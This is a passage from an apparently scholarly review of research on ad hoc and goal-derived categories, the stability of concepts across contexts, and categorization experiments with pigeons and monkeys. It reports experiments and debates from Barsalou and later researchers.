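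Still, once a student had remembered one word from an ad hoc group, she tended to remember more of the others than she would have from a random group. Barsalou then gave the students the names of the categories and let them try again. They reached 10.75 of the ad hoc groups and 11.75 of the common ones, a difference that wasn't reliable. Much of their earlier trouble had been in finding the categories.

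In the last experiment, 24 students had to work out the category from its members. A typical common set was apple, orange, banana and peach. One of the ad hoc sets, "ways to make friends," was harder. Its members were "get involved in local politics," "get rich," "have a garage sale" and "go to school." Half of the students first read a story that supplied a goal, which for this set was about a man who has moved to California and can't make any friends.

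Students found a label for every common set, with or without a story. For the ad hoc sets, they found one 97 percent of the time with the story and 83 percent without it. Labeling the ad hoc sets without the story was harder than the 83 percent suggests, because the students' labels differed widely. Six judges sorted the labels by meaning and found that a dozen students had typically come up with nearly six different categories for the same ad hoc set without the story, and about two with it. Students also rated their own labels as less appropriate without the story, at 3.4 out of 7 against 6.1.

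The context in this experiment was a story that supplied a goal, and the goal almost fully compensated for what was missing from memory. With a story, students found the ad hoc categories about as easy to label as the common ones. Barsalou thought it was good that people don't think of such categories the rest of the time, since it would be distracting to think of emergency firewood whenever they saw a chair. He suspected that an apple always makes people think of fruit, but makes them think of picnics only when they are planning one. He had made a similar argument a year earlier about the properties of things.

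### Category size and long names

Barsalou considered two other explanations for these differences. One is that his ad hoc categories had more members. There are many more things with a smell than there are vegetables, so two people naming smelly things are less likely to name the same ones, however familiar the category is.

He had two replies. First, if people were only drawing from a larger or smaller pool, items named by more than 15 of the 20 students should be the rarest kind. Ad hoc categories had no such items, but the average common category had 1.21, more than the .77 named by 11 to 15 students. A few members therefore seem to have an especially strong link to the category. Second, how often people named an item correlated more closely with its typicality ranking in common categories (.90) than in ad hoc ones (.65). The labelling experiment seems to me better evidence than either,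 since the students there had the members in front of them and didn't have to draw any from a pool.

The other explanation, which applies to the memory experiment, is that a long name like "plunder taken by conquerors" may be harder to remember than "fruit". Barsalou checked whether students were worse at getting back to categories with longer names and found almost no relation, with correlations of .04 among the ad hoc categories and -.16 among the common ones. With only 12 categories of each type, he could easily have missed a modest effect. But name length can't explain why students also recalled fewer words from the ad hoc groups they did get back to.

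### What a typicality judgment needs

Researchers had found typicality differences in every common category they had looked at. Barsalou's results show that people can produce these differences without a stored summary of the category, so the differences alone don't establish that one exists. Seven of the nine ad hoc categories in the typicality experiment were also among the 12 in the memory experiment, where the ad hoc groups were no easier to retrieve than random words. Yet people agreed about the good and bad examples of the ad hoc categories as well as they did for fruit.

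They could do this because the category's name states the relevant property. Someone who reads "things that can float" only has to consider how well that property fits a sailboat or a basketball. She still needs long-term memory for what she knows about sailboats and basketballs. Since nearly every judgment involves long-term memory in this way, the storage criterion depends on whether the person has stored anything about the category itself.

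The argument shows only that typicality judgments are not evidence for a stored concept of fruit. The recall and labelling results suggest that people do have one.

Even a sharply defined category can have more and less typical members. People found some floating things more typical than others, although something either can float or can't. Barsalou suggests that this is partly because things can meet a condition to different degrees or with different frequency. Coffee smells more strongly than milk, and sailboats spend more time afloat than basketballs. Irrelevant properties may also count, as when a doctor who fits the stereotype seems a better example of a doctor.

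Barsalou's belief that people judge typicality in the same way for both kinds of category is less certain. Equal agreement doesn't prove it, because two different methods could give equally consistent answers. The basis of the judgments certainly differs. A typical bird resembles other birds, but Barsalou found in his 1981 dissertation that resemblance to other members made no difference to typicality in categories that cut across the natural clusters. For things not to eat on a diet, for example, typicality went up with the number of calories. He explained that the comparison is the same, but the idea of the category contains only the properties that matter for the goal, so other properties have no effect. Nosofsky's formula can similarly exclude a feature by giving it an attention weight of zero.

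Barsalou (2026), in *Ad Hoc Categories*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, writes that something is a better example of an ad hoc category the closer it comes to an ideal, a feature that would serve the goal perfectly. The ideal diet food has zero calories, though hardly any real food does. Later research found that ideals affect ordinary categories too. Being highly nutritious and resembling other vegetables both make something a better example of a vegetable.

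People also seem to form ad hoc categories differently, starting with requirements and then looking for examples that meet them. In the 2026 account, a person planning a holiday starts from a general idea of a trip, with slots for a destination, transport and luggage, and then adds requirements. Somebody in Glasgow might want a place she can reach by train with few changes, which gives her a category that could include Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. In 1983, Barsalou suggested that people find members by going through more familiar categories and checking each item, such as checking the local restaurants for one with big windows facing west for the sunset. Because both accounts put the requirements first, they fit poorly with the 2018 survey's use of ad hoc categories to illustrate the idea that categories are based on examples.

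### False memories of things nobody saw

Besides typicality, researchers have linked false memories to stored categories. Many people who study a list such as table, couch, bed and desk later "remember" seeing chair. The usual explanation relies on associations that people had before the experiment.

Soro, Ferreira and colleagues (2017), in *Ad hoc categories and false memories*, tested people's memory for lists of items that serve a particular goal, such as going for a picnic. People falsely recognised unlisted items that fitted the goal, even without being told the category's name. This still happened when the researchers controlled for how strongly the listed words were already associated with the unlisted ones.

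That seems to conflict with the 1983 memory experiment, in which students with ad hoc lists wrote down hardly any words that they hadn't seen. The difference may lie in the test. To write down a wrong word, a person has to come up with it herself, which requires a link from the category to the word. In a recognition test, the experimenter shows her the word and she only has to notice that it fits. If so, people can again make the comparison for ad hoc categories but lack the links.

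In a follow-up, *Memory illusions and category malleability* (2020), Soro, Ferreira and colleagues put the goal in competition with a familiar category. Seventy-five students in Lisbon studied ten lists that mixed typical members of a category, such as sports, with typical members of a goal-based part of it, such as sports that are good for backache. The test included words that hadn't been on the lists, some typical of the whole category (basketball) and some typical of the goal-based part (yoga).

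When students saw the ordinary category name, they falsely recognised 27 percent of the basketball-type words and 20 percent of the yoga-type words. With the backache-type name, the figures were 16 and 20 percent. The backache-type name therefore reduced false memories of basketball-type words but did not increase false memories of yoga-type words. In three further experiments, some people saw lists made up entirely of good members of the narrower category, together with its name. They falsely recognised more yoga-type words than basketball-type ones, even when they had to answer quickly. A goal that someone has just read can therefore affect what she misremembers, though when a familiar category favours other words, the list also seems to have to fit the goal.

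A made-up category can also help people remember correctly. In *Examining the semantic relatedness effect on working memory with ad hoc categories*, Ishiguro, Guitard and Saint-Aubin (2025) showed people sets of seemingly unrelated words, such as bone, fly and car, with or without the label "things that dogs chase." The label had a substantial effect on long-term memory. Its effect on working memory, the few things a person can hold in mind at once, was small and did not appear in one of the four experiments. People can evidently use a category they have just met to form lasting memories of its members, but this is very different from already having the category in memory.

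### From the first camping trip to the tenth

Barsalou thought that ad hoc categories can become established through repeated use. Someone holding her first garage sale has to work out what to sell, but after a few more sales she has a settled idea of what to include. The category of things to take camping can become established in the same way.

Barsalou describes an unpublished experiment with Brian Ross that produced this change in a week. After seeing a long list of words from common categories, people can say roughly how many were birds or tools, even if they weren't told they would be asked. The usual explanation is that each word automatically activates its category, and these activations in effect provide a count. Ross and Barsalou at first found no such ability for ad hoc categories. After people had worked with the categories repeatedly for a week, they could estimate the counts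 as well as they could for common ones.

The items had no more in common at the end of the week than at the start, so memory changed without any change in the world. Conversely, birds share a cluster of properties whether or not anyone has learned about them, but small children don't yet have strong links for many common categories. Barsalou cites a dissertation that traced part of children's poor performance with such categories to this lack of strong links. So whether a category follows the natural clusters is a separate question from whether a person has stored it.

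For this reason, Barsalou later introduced a wider term, goal-derived categories, for all categories that serve a goal and cut across the clusters, whether familiar or not. Many are familiar enough to have their own words. In the 2026 entry, Barsalou gives the example of food, which includes apples, salmon and bread because people eat them, but excludes most of the plants and animals that resemble them. Buyer, seller and payment are other examples. A newer use of "ad hoc" applies it to all concepts, on the grounds that they adapt to every situation. Barsalou also objects to this use because it lumps two different phenomena together.

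Two of the 12 ad hoc categories in the memory test from Barsalou's 1983 experiments were "can be eaten" and "is a liquid." He had picked his categories by intuition, and these two can't have been new to anyone. They probably don't explain the poor result, since familiar categories should, if anything, have made the ad hoc groups easier to remember. But they show that "ad hoc" was a loose label even for the original materials.

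Sôro used a much larger sample, asking 425 psychology students in Lisbon to list members of categories. Sixty-three of the categories were ad hoc, including things for getting a cat down from a tree and fruits to throw at people, and ten were common. The results repeat the 1983 finding, but with a smaller gap between common and ad hoc categories. On average, 79 percent of people gave the most popular answer in the common categories. The figure was about 70 percent for ad hoc categories that mixed different kinds of thing, and 65 percent for those within one kind, such as fruit. The differences were reliable only for the fourth and fifth most popular answers.

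Individual categories also varied widely around the averages. The share of people who gave the most popular answer ran from about a third to 100 percent in the ad hoc categories and from 65 to 92 percent in the common ones. Some ad hoc categories therefore produced more consistent answers than any of the common ones.

This makes it hard to use storage as a dividing line. Machery's definition requires a concept to be in long-term memory, so a keen camper must acquire a concept of camping equipment between her first trip and her tenth, even if she packs the same things every time. Nobody has said how strong the links in memory would have to be. Whether a category is stored would also differ from person to person. Sôro points out that "things that are flammable", which most students would have to put together on the spot, may be a permanent category for a firefighter.

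## Whether a word always brings the same properties to mind

Barsalou's idea about apples, fruit and picnics grew out of his earlier work on the properties of things. In *Context-Independent and Context-Dependent Information in Concepts* (1982), he proposed that some properties come to mind whenever a person reads a word, while others come to mind only when the context makes them relevant. In his main experiment, the context was a single sentence.

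### Skunks and roofs

On each trial, a volunteer read a sentence with its subject underlined. Several seconds later a property appeared, and she had to say whether the subject had it. For "skunk" the property was "has a smell", which Barsalou expected to be context-independent. For "roof" it was "can be walked upon", which he expected to be context-dependent. Some sentences made the property relevant, such as one about a skunk stinking up the neighbourhood or a roof creaking under a repairman. Others didn't, such as one about a skunk under a willow or a newly renovated roof. These are the average times for each type of property:

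| Time to answer | After an unrelated sentence | After a related sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Context-independent properties | 1,113 ms | 1,145 ms |
| Context-dependent properties | 1,404 ms | 1,259 ms |

A related sentence made people 145 milliseconds faster on properties like the roof's. It didn't speed them up on properties like the skunk's, where they were slightly slower, but not reliably so. Barsalou's explanation was that reading "skunk" had already brought the smell to mind, so a sentence about the smell didn't help.

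He also asked people how similar two things were, with or without the name of a category that included both. Including the name raised the average rating from 2.52 to 3.67 for pairs from ad hoc categories, but didn't raise it for pairs from common categories. One would expect this if the name of an ad hoc category brings to mind a shared property that people hadn't been thinking of. A dog and a blanket seem more alike once someone mentions things to save from a fire, whereas people already think of a robin and a sparrow as birds.

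Barsalou put both kinds of property inside the concept. The context-independent ones form the core of a word's meaning, and the context-dependent ones explain why its meaning varies. In Machery's terms, the fact that roofs can bear a person's weight would be background knowledge and not part of the concept. This fact fits neither half of the 2018 survey's distinction, because it is general, lasting knowledge about roofs but its use depends on context.

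The timings don't show whether the smell was in mind before the question appeared. It may only have been very easy to find once somebody asked about it, and people were already answering about as fast as they could. Researchers on word processing have also long disagreed about whether a sentence affects which information a word activates in the first place or only what happens to that information afterwards, as Rubio-Fernández (2008) explains in *Concept narrowing*. The delay of several seconds before the question makes these two possibilities hard to tell apart. Everyone who read "roof" might have thought briefly of walking on it, and lost the thought unless the sentence kept it in mind.

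The sentences also either supported a property or were neutral about it. None of the examples suggests that the property is absent, as a sentence about a skunk with no scent glands would.

Truman and Kutas (2024), in *Flexible Conceptual Representations*, a review of the evidence from psychology and neuroscience, also object that nobody has a clear way to tell in advance which properties are context-independent. If researchers can identify them only by finding that context makes no difference, the theory can't make predictions about new words.

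### The same person two weeks later

Five years later, in 1987, Barsalou took a much more sceptical position. He argued that stable concepts in long-term memory are an "analytic fiction", and that people construct a concept when they need one, from whichever part of their knowledge suits the occasion. Most of his evidence came from his own unpublished studies. Scott (2003) reviews this evidence critically in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*.

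Part of the evidence was that people disagreed about typicality. In 20 groups, the average correlation between two people's ratings ranged from .30 to .60. The same person's ratings also changed over time. When people rated the same items again after delays of up to a month, their two sets of ratings correlated at about .80, except when the delay was only an hour. In 1984 Francis Bellezza found similar variation when he asked people to make lists twice, a week apart. For members of categories, the overlap was .69 between a person's own two lists and .44 between different people's. For properties of things, it was about .50 and .20. In 1993 Barsalou reported that when people defined the same words, such as "bird", twice, two weeks apart, their definitions overlapped by only about 66 percent.

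Typicality also changed with the sentence and with the point of view people took. In a 1983 study by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people read about two secretaries gossiping over a beverage during their morning break. They then rated coffee and tea as much better examples of beverages than they did without the sentence. Barsalou found that American students rated robins and sparrows as typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks as typical from what they thought was a Chinese one.

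Scott doesn't think any of this shows that concepts are unstable. He points out that people were more consistent when they rated items than when they came up with their own, as one would expect if rating gives them access to something fixed. When people changed their ratings, it was mostly for items of middling typicality, where it is easy to choose a different number on a seven-point scale. Their answers also varied less when they ranked the items instead of rating them. A correlation of .80 is compatible with a fixed concept too. If a person's underlying opinion never changed, careless use of the scale would only have to account for a fifth of the variation in her ratings.

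The 66 percent figure is also compatible with a fixed concept from which people retrieve different properties on different occasions. Suppose someone knows 12 things about birds, never learns or forgets any, and lists eight of them at random whenever she is asked for a definition. Each item has a two-in-three chance of being listed, so on average two thirds of her first definition will reappear in her second.

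A person whose knowledge of birds was shifting could produce the same 66 percent. But the example shows that "concepts are stable" can mean two things: that the knowledge in long-term memory stays the same, or that the same part of it comes to mind on each occasion. The second doesn't follow from the first, and most of Barsalou's findings are direct evidence only about the second.

Scott argues that the sentence led people to put together a narrower concept, something like "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", and to rate coffee against that, while their concept of a beverage stayed the same. This is plausible for the secretaries, but the argument is risky to use freely. If every change in behaviour counts as a switch to a different concept, no experiment could show that a concept had changed.

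Scott then tested the effect of another kind of context, the list of items a person sees. In typicality studies, people usually get a booklet with a category at the top of each page and its members underneath. They might work out what "animal" means from the list, and their ratings would then fit what the listed animals have in common. Scott gave 32 students these booklets, while another 31 saw the items one at a time on a screen, in random order, mixed with items from nine other categories. If people consult a concept that doesn't depend on the list, the two groups should agree, and Scott concludes that the evidence supports the traditional view. However, the main comparison is between group averages, which can hide individual disagreement, and it doesn't test whether the sentence a word appears in matters.

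### Concepts made on the spot

Casasanto and Lupyan have taken Barsalou's scepticism further than he did. In *Ad hoc cognition* (2011), they ask how people can use their concepts so flexibly if the concepts are stable, and suggest that the stability may be an illusion. On their view, people construct every concept, category and word meaning afresh each time they use it, so that "no idea is ever the same twice". They set out the full argument in a 2015 chapter, "All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts".

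On this account, a word is a cue that sets off mental activity, which also depends on the physical, social and linguistic context. The activity is often similar from one occasion to the next because people meet similar cues in similar situations. A researcher who averages over many occasions will find that skunks usually make people think of smell, and may call smell the core of the concept, but that core exists only in the average. Casasanto and Lupyan point out that people call a small stone sculpture of a tiger a tiger, though it is neither large nor furry.

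Truman and Kutas reply that the tiger example can also support the other side. Almost everyone agrees to call the sculpture a tiger, which is hard to explain if each person is improvising. People also largely agree when they list the features of things. In *Articulating Context-Dependence*, Hernández-Conde sees the main weakness of the ad hoc view instead as its lack of a worked-out theory, and tries to supply one by combining the view with prototype theory.

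Barsalou's 1983 memory experiment is also hard to reconcile with the view that all concepts are ad hoc. If they were, in his original sense, students should have found the fruits on a list as hard to recall as the things to save from a fire, but they recalled the fruits more easily. Casasanto and Lupyan could answer that "fruit" is a better cue because people have used it so often. But then all that use must have left something in memory, and it is unclear why that shouldn't count as a concept.

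In *Putting concepts into context* (2016), Yee and Thompson-Schill reach a similar position from a survey of experiments. They imagine a chef who searches a basket for a perfectly yellow lemon and later peels one for a garnish, and they ask whether she is thinking about the same thing both times. They argue that a concept and its context are so closely linked that there may be no clear line between them. Barsalou summarises their position as the view that concepts have no fixed content and no cores.

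Part of the dispute is about who has the burden of proof. Brain-imaging studies have found that "kick the ball" activates the motor system more than "do not kick the ball". Bradford Mahon and Gregory Hickok, who doubt that motor activity is part of a word's meaning, take "kick" to mean the same in both. A blog post from the Psychonomic Society, *#symbodiment should be #symbodimeaning*, asks how they know. The shared word isn't enough to show this unless one assumes that each word has exactly one concept. The question is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who says the concepts are different. An experiment can measure which properties come to mind, but it can't by itself settle how much they may change before the concept counts as a new one.

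### Whether anything comes to mind every time

Even a property as typical as a lemon's colour seems not to come to mind every time people read the word. Reading a word usually makes people a little faster to respond to a related word that follows, an effect called priming. If "lemon" always activated yellow, it should prime "daffodil". Yee and Thompson-Schill report that it ordinarily doesn't, but that it does if people have just done an unrelated task that made them attend to colour, such as naming the colour of the ink in which words appear. Diane Pecher and colleagues found the same for shape in 1998. "Coin" primed "button" only after people had judged the shapes of things.

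Other researchers have found priming for colour or shape without this preparation, so the evidence is mixed. But the experiments in which priming appeared only after preparation still show that a familiar, obvious property can have no measurable effect.

The properties a word brings to mind also depend on what people are doing at the time. In one experiment that Yee and Thompson-Schill describe, people held three musical tones in memory while they judged statements about objects. Remembering the tones made it harder to confirm that blenders can be loud than that lemons can be yellow. Remembering three meaningless shapes had the opposite effect. In another experiment, people named pictures while making hand movements that didn't fit the objects. The movements interfered more with naming things people often handle, such as pencils, than with naming tigers.

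Lauren Lebois, Christine Wilson-Mendenhall and Barsalou (2015) argued against conceptual cores in *Are Automatic Conceptual Cores the Gold Standard of Semantic Processing?* They studied words strongly linked to a direction, such as "sky" with up. If that link were automatic, people should always respond to "sky" faster with an upward movement than a downward one. In three experiments, this advantage depended on whether the context had made the vertical dimension salient. The researchers concluded that not even the most salient features of a word's meaning become active automatically. This contradicts Barsalou's 1982 proposal that some properties are context-independent.

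Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum (2006) recorded the electrical activity of people's brains as they read. They measured the N400, a change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits badly with what came before. On its own, the sentence "the peanut was in love" produced a larger N400 than "the peanut was salted". When the sentences came at the end of a story about a dancing peanut that had fallen in love, "the peanut was salted" produced the larger N400.

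A few sentences of fiction were thus enough to override a familiar fact about peanuts. But the N400 measures how well a word fits, and "salted" could fit badly even if saltiness had briefly come to mind. Scott could also say, as he does about the secretaries, that the readers had made up a new concept of a cartoon peanut and left their old one alone. The experiment is a better answer to Barsalou's 1982 study, whose sentences never contradicted the properties. That study could show only that smell comes to mind without a prompt from the sentence. The peanut result suggests that a sentence contradicting a property might have kept it from coming to mind.

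Machery defended the opposite position in a 2015 chapter, "By Default: Concepts Are Accessed in a Context-Independent Manner". Machery and other defenders of stable cores argue that if retrieval always depended on context, Barsalou's skunk sentences should have made a difference, and they didn't. There is also some evidence from brain imaging that important properties come to mind even when they aren't needed. In a 2008 study by Klaus Hoenig and colleagues, people judged whether attributes such as "elongated" or "cut" fitted objects such as a knife or an orange. Actions matter most for tools, and brain areas involved in action showed some activity even when the question was about how a tool looked. For natural objects, visual areas stayed active when the question was about an action. The less important kind of information did not show this effect.

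These findings support a weaker claim than Machery's definition of a concept, which covers most higher cognitive abilities, because the skunk experiment varied the sentence but not the task. Someone who quickly confirms that skunks smell might not use that fact when she reasons about what skunks eat. *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* makes this objection more generally, denying that any body of knowledge is the default across most higher cognition. It proposes that a person has several concepts for the same category, each linking different kinds of information, and that context strongly affects which information she uses.

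### What stays in memory

Evidence about the knowledge itself is scarcer, because an experimenter can only observe it in use. Following a proposal by Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott, Truman and Kutas use "representation" for what a person has in mind on a particular occasion and "concept" for the general knowledge behind it. They say that experiments give no direct access to concepts.

Studies that tested the same people twice provide some indirect evidence. In Bellezza's study, two people's property lists overlapped by about .20, but one person's lists from two different weeks overlapped by about .50. In typicality ratings, too, people agreed with themselves better than with each other. So something particular to each person lasts for a week or more. If people built concepts from cues alone, we couldn't explain this, since everyone in the study got the same cues. Casasanto and Lupyan would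 have to include each person's history among the ingredients, and people have to store that history somewhere.

Anna Basso and colleagues (1988) described a patient with brain damage who could name pictures of man-made objects but not of natural ones such as animals and fruit. The patient could still say whether a camel lives in Italy, but not whether it has a humped or a smooth back. This difficulty didn't depend on the sentence or the task, so it is unlikely to be ordinary variation in what comes to mind. It seems that a person can lose knowledge of how natural things look but keep other knowledge about them. If so, a person can retrieve some parts of the concept of a camel without the others.

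Stored knowledge also changes with experience. Yee and Thompson-Schill cite a study in which people spent three weeks learning to classify unfamiliar objects. Some pointed at the objects as they learned, and others mimed an action towards them. When they later sorted the objects' written names, those who had mimed showed early activity in motor areas of the brain, and those who had pointed did not. Similarly, in professional musicians but not in other people, pictures of musical instruments activate hearing-related areas more than pictures of other objects do.

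Yee and Thompson-Schill admit that the effects of context might be consistent with basically static concepts, if context only changes which parts become active. They reject this view mainly because a static framework doesn't easily accommodate learning. But this argument is weaker than it looks, since hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that concepts never change. Machery's definition and the 2024 glossary both allow for change. For example, a musician's concept of a violin can change over ten years of practice and still be the same on any given day, whether she is reading about an orchestra or a repair shop.

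*Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* uses learning to argue the other way. It distinguishes two stages of a concept, storage and use. A stored concept has to be stable enough to collect new information, while the concept in use depends on context, which lets people adapt to changing surroundings. If a person reads today that skunks are good swimmers and remembers it next month, the new fact must have been attached to something that lasted in between.

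According to the theory of controlled semantic cognition, the same division exists in the brain. One system, spread over many areas, stores knowledge. A second, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, controls which part of that knowledge is used, and this control makes the use of concepts flexible. Supporting this, Rocco Chiou and colleagues (2018) asked people to pair ketchup with mustard, because both are condiments, or with a fire extinguisher, because both are red. The control system was more active during the unusual pairing by colour.

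Truman and Kutas object that activity also increased in visual areas, which belong to the system that is supposed to hold stable knowledge. This isn't a strong objection, because knowledge has to become active before anyone can use it, and the increase could mean only that people were consulting what they knew about colour. Only a change in the knowledge itself would refute the theory. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* also concludes that the brain supports both kinds of similarity between things, one that depends on context and one that doesn't.

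The line between storage and use may still be less sharp than these theories suggest, because using knowledge seems to affect what is stored. Connell and Lynott argue that retrieval is "not a passive read-only access of memory" but alters what it retrieves. In an experiment by Pecher and colleagues (2004), people were faster to confirm that an apple can be shiny if they had earlier confirmed that it can be green, another visual property, than if they had confirmed that it can be tart. This happened even with 12 or 18 other trials in between. In a 1974 study by Richard Barclay and colleagues, some people read about a man lifting a piano and others about a man tuning one. Later, "something heavy" was a better reminder of the piano for the first group, and "something with a nice sound" for the second.

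Both experiments show that a particular use of a word leaves a trace, but neither shows that the trace becomes part of the general concept. The people who read about the lifted piano may only have remembered the sentence. The visual properties of apples come to mind more easily for a few minutes, but that effect could well be gone by the next day. To show that retrieval changes the concept itself, researchers would need to find the effect long afterwards, in a setting that doesn't remind people of the first.

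### Replacing the core with a probability

If context affects every property, but some less than others, perhaps there aren't two kinds of property. Truman and Kutas suggest asking how likely each property is to come to mind, and how strongly, instead of whether a core exists. They find some support in a 2021 study by Leticia Vivas and colleagues, in which people were fastest to confirm properties that most people list for a thing and slowest to confirm those that hardly anyone lists.

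They adopt a proposal that Lebois and colleagues made in 2015. The chance that a property comes to mind depends on how often the person has processed it in the past, and on how relevant it is now. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives one way of combining the two:

$$\frac{P(f \mid c)}{1 - P(f \mid c)} = \frac{P(f)}{1 - P(f)} \times R$$

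Here *P(f)* is the chance that property *f* comes to mind in a neutral context, and *P(f | c)* is the chance in context *c*. *R* measures how strongly the context favours the property. It is 1 when the context is neutral, above 1 when the context makes the property relevant, and below 1 when the context makes the property less likely to come to mind.

For the starting values, Truman and Kutas suggest using how many people mention a property when they describe a thing. When 30 people described cherries, 27 mentioned that they are red and 15 that they are round, which gives .90 and .50. The values of *R* below are made up to show how the rule behaves:

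| Context | Red | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (*R* = 1) | .90 | .50 |
| Makes the property relevant (*R* = 4) | .97 | .80 |
| Works strongly against it (*R* = 1/20) | .31 | .05 |

A helpful sentence raises the chance of "round" by .30 but the chance of "red" by only .07, because the chance of "red" was already near its maximum. The rule thus produces the pattern Barsalou found with roofs and skunks, without sorting properties into two kinds. The last line corresponds to the peanut in love. A context that conflicts strongly enough with a property can keep it out of mind, even if it is the most familiar one.

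The rule also suggests a way to meet Truman and Kutas's own complaint about the 1982 theory. Researchers could use lists of properties to predict in advance how much a sentence should help. But the lists measure how many people mention a property, not how often it occurs to any one of them. If 15 people always think of cherries as round and the other 15 never do, the figure is still .50. Researchers would also need to measure *R* independently, or they could choose whatever value fits the result.

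Markus Werning and colleagues (2019) tested a model of this kind on sentences in German. In one story, Maria is making cakes for a buffet, and in another she is practising for a picture of a buffet. Readers had to predict what she was about to do with the cream. "Whip" goes with cream in general, but "draw" fits the second story. Werning and colleagues compared a model that used only how often words occur together, a model that used only relevance to the story, and a model that combined the two by Bayes' rule. The combined model best explained both the words people chose and the size of their N400. It had the advantage of using two sources of information, so the result is better evidence that both matter than that the mind follows Bayes' rule. The study also tested which word people expect next, which is less direct evidence of which properties of cream come to mind.

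Recent brain research has looked for the same mixture of habit and context outside the usual lists of words. Concrete words, such as names of objects, and abstract words are commonly found to involve different areas of the brain. *When abstract becomes concrete, naturalistic encoding of concepts in the brain* (2024) proposes that this stable division is an average over the situations in which people usually meet the words. While people watched films, the difference shrank when the researchers took account of what was on the screen. The brain's response to abstract words was more like its response to concrete ones when the scene was closely related to their meaning, and the response to concrete words was more like that to abstract ones when it wasn't.

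Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, apply the ad hoc view to the older debate over whether speakers of different languages think differently. They argue that researchers can reinterpret the experiments on this question by treating all concepts as constructions that are sensitive to context. A difference between speakers of two languages could then appear when a task gives language a role and disappear when it doesn't.

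A finding like that would not show whether the two groups of speakers have different knowledge in long-term memory or use the same knowledge differently. Truman and Kutas think a strong test of their proposal would need many properties of each thing, ranked by importance, and several contexts for each. Most experiments so far, including Barsalou's, have compared only one or two kinds of property at a time.

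## Pigeons and infants that sort pictures

Unlike the participants in the experiments so far, pigeons and babies can't follow instructions or say what comes to mind, so researchers have to work out what they know from what they peck at, look at or pick up. Correct sorting is weak evidence that they have a concept, because a vending machine can sort coins without one.

### Pigeons that peck at people

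In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons hundreds of colour slides and gave them food for pecking only when the slide included a person. The people varied in number, size, position and clothing. Urcuioli reports in *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence*, a review of research on birds, that the pigeons soon pecked rapidly at the slides with people and left the others alone. They did much the same with slides they had never seen before.

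According to Dittrich and Adam (2010), Herrnstein and Loveland first thought the task was easy because the pigeons already had a concept of people and only had to apply it to the photographs. Dittrich and Adam object that birds may not see photographs as we do. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago, and their visual systems have evolved separately since.

In "Natural Concepts in Pigeons", Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) went on to use slides of trees, water and one particular person. The pigeons still sorted the slides well when these included hard cases, such as distant trees, and near misses, such as celery and a vine climbing a wall. No simple visual feature distinguishes all the tree slides from the rest, so Herrnstein and colleagues suggested that the birds relied on what Wittgenstein called family resemblance, a set of overlapping similarities.

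The pigeons do seem to have grouped pictures by appearance. Urcuioli describes experiments in which Edward Wasserman and colleagues taught pigeons to peck one of four keys depending on whether a slide showed a cat, a chair, a car or a flower. Other pigeons saw the same slides, but the correct key varied arbitrarily from one flower to another. They learned this too, but more slowly and less accurately. Pigeons trained with a single picture from each group did no better than chance on new pictures, while those trained with 12 were very accurate.

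But a pigeon can sort pictures well without knowing what they show. As Hampton mentions, some pigeons have learned to find cancerous tissue in X-rays about as well as human pathologists, presumably without any idea of what cancer is.

Exemplar theory can explain all of this. A bird that remembered enough slides and pecked at whatever most resembled the rewarded ones, judging resemblance by Medin and Schaffer's rule or something like it, would also sort new pictures correctly.

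### Changing the reward for a few

In 1984, the psychologist Stephen Lea proposed a stricter test. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at pictures of fruit, and the experimenter then stops rewarding it for the apples and pears. If the pigeon has a concept of fruit, it should soon stop pecking at bananas too, although it has learned nothing new about bananas. In *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues state that this tests more than perception only if the change spreads further than the resemblance among the category's members can explain. A pigeon that stopped pecking at quinces because they look like pears would not show that it has a concept of fruit.

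Pigeons that sort photographs well can fail this test. In a 1989 experiment by Ramesh Bhatt and Wasserman, which the website Behaviorist Book Club summarises, pigeons learned to classify 48 pictures and then learned new responses to four of them. The new learning didn't carry over to the other 44 pictures, where the pigeons' answers fitted the original training better than the new training.

William Vaughan's 1988 experiment ruled out resemblance as an explanation. He divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets of 20 and rewarded pigeons for pecking at the slides in one set but not the other. After a number of sessions he switched which set was rewarded, and he repeated this reversal many times. The slides in a set had nothing special in common except that pecking at them was rewarded at the same times.

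A pigeon that had learned 40 separate facts would have to relearn each one after every reversal, and would get nearly everything wrong at first. Vaughan scored the pigeons by the probability that they would respond more to a rewarded slide than to an unrewarded one, so a pigeon that couldn't tell them apart would score .5. Goodman (2011), in *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*, reproduces their scores for the first 40 trials after each reversal, which began low and gradually rose as the reversals went on. Eventually the pigeons needed to see only a few slides after a reversal before they changed their responses to the others.

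Critics replied that the pigeons had seen the same slides through so many reversals that they might have learned separately, for each slide, how to respond before and after a reversal. Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories*, tested this objection with two Japanese monkeys. Some abstract pictures predicted fruit juice and others predicted salty water, and the outcomes occasionally switched. With familiar sets of eight pictures, the monkeys learned to switch quickly, though only after more than 200 sessions. They always got the first picture after a switch wrong, but they got the other seven right straight away in 87 percent of sessions for one monkey and 91 percent for the other. Guessing would have produced that result less than 1 percent of the time.

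The monkeys then saw new sets of pictures, whose outcomes had never switched before. At the first switch, they needed an average of 2.4 and 2.0 rounds to get every picture right again, about the same as with the familiar sets. If they had only memorised two responses for each familiar picture, they should have done much worse.

Hosokawa and colleagues conclude that the monkeys grouped pictures with the same outcome into a category. But the monkeys could instead have remembered each picture separately and learned a single rule from practice, which was that after a surprise they should do the opposite of what they remembered for every picture. This rule would work just as well with new pictures. The monkeys also took longer to learn larger sets, of up to 20 pictures, but switched no less accurately. Hosokawa's group counts this as further evidence for a category, but monkeys following the rule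 would show the same pattern.

Experiments with more than two possible responses avoid this problem. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, describes one with three stages:

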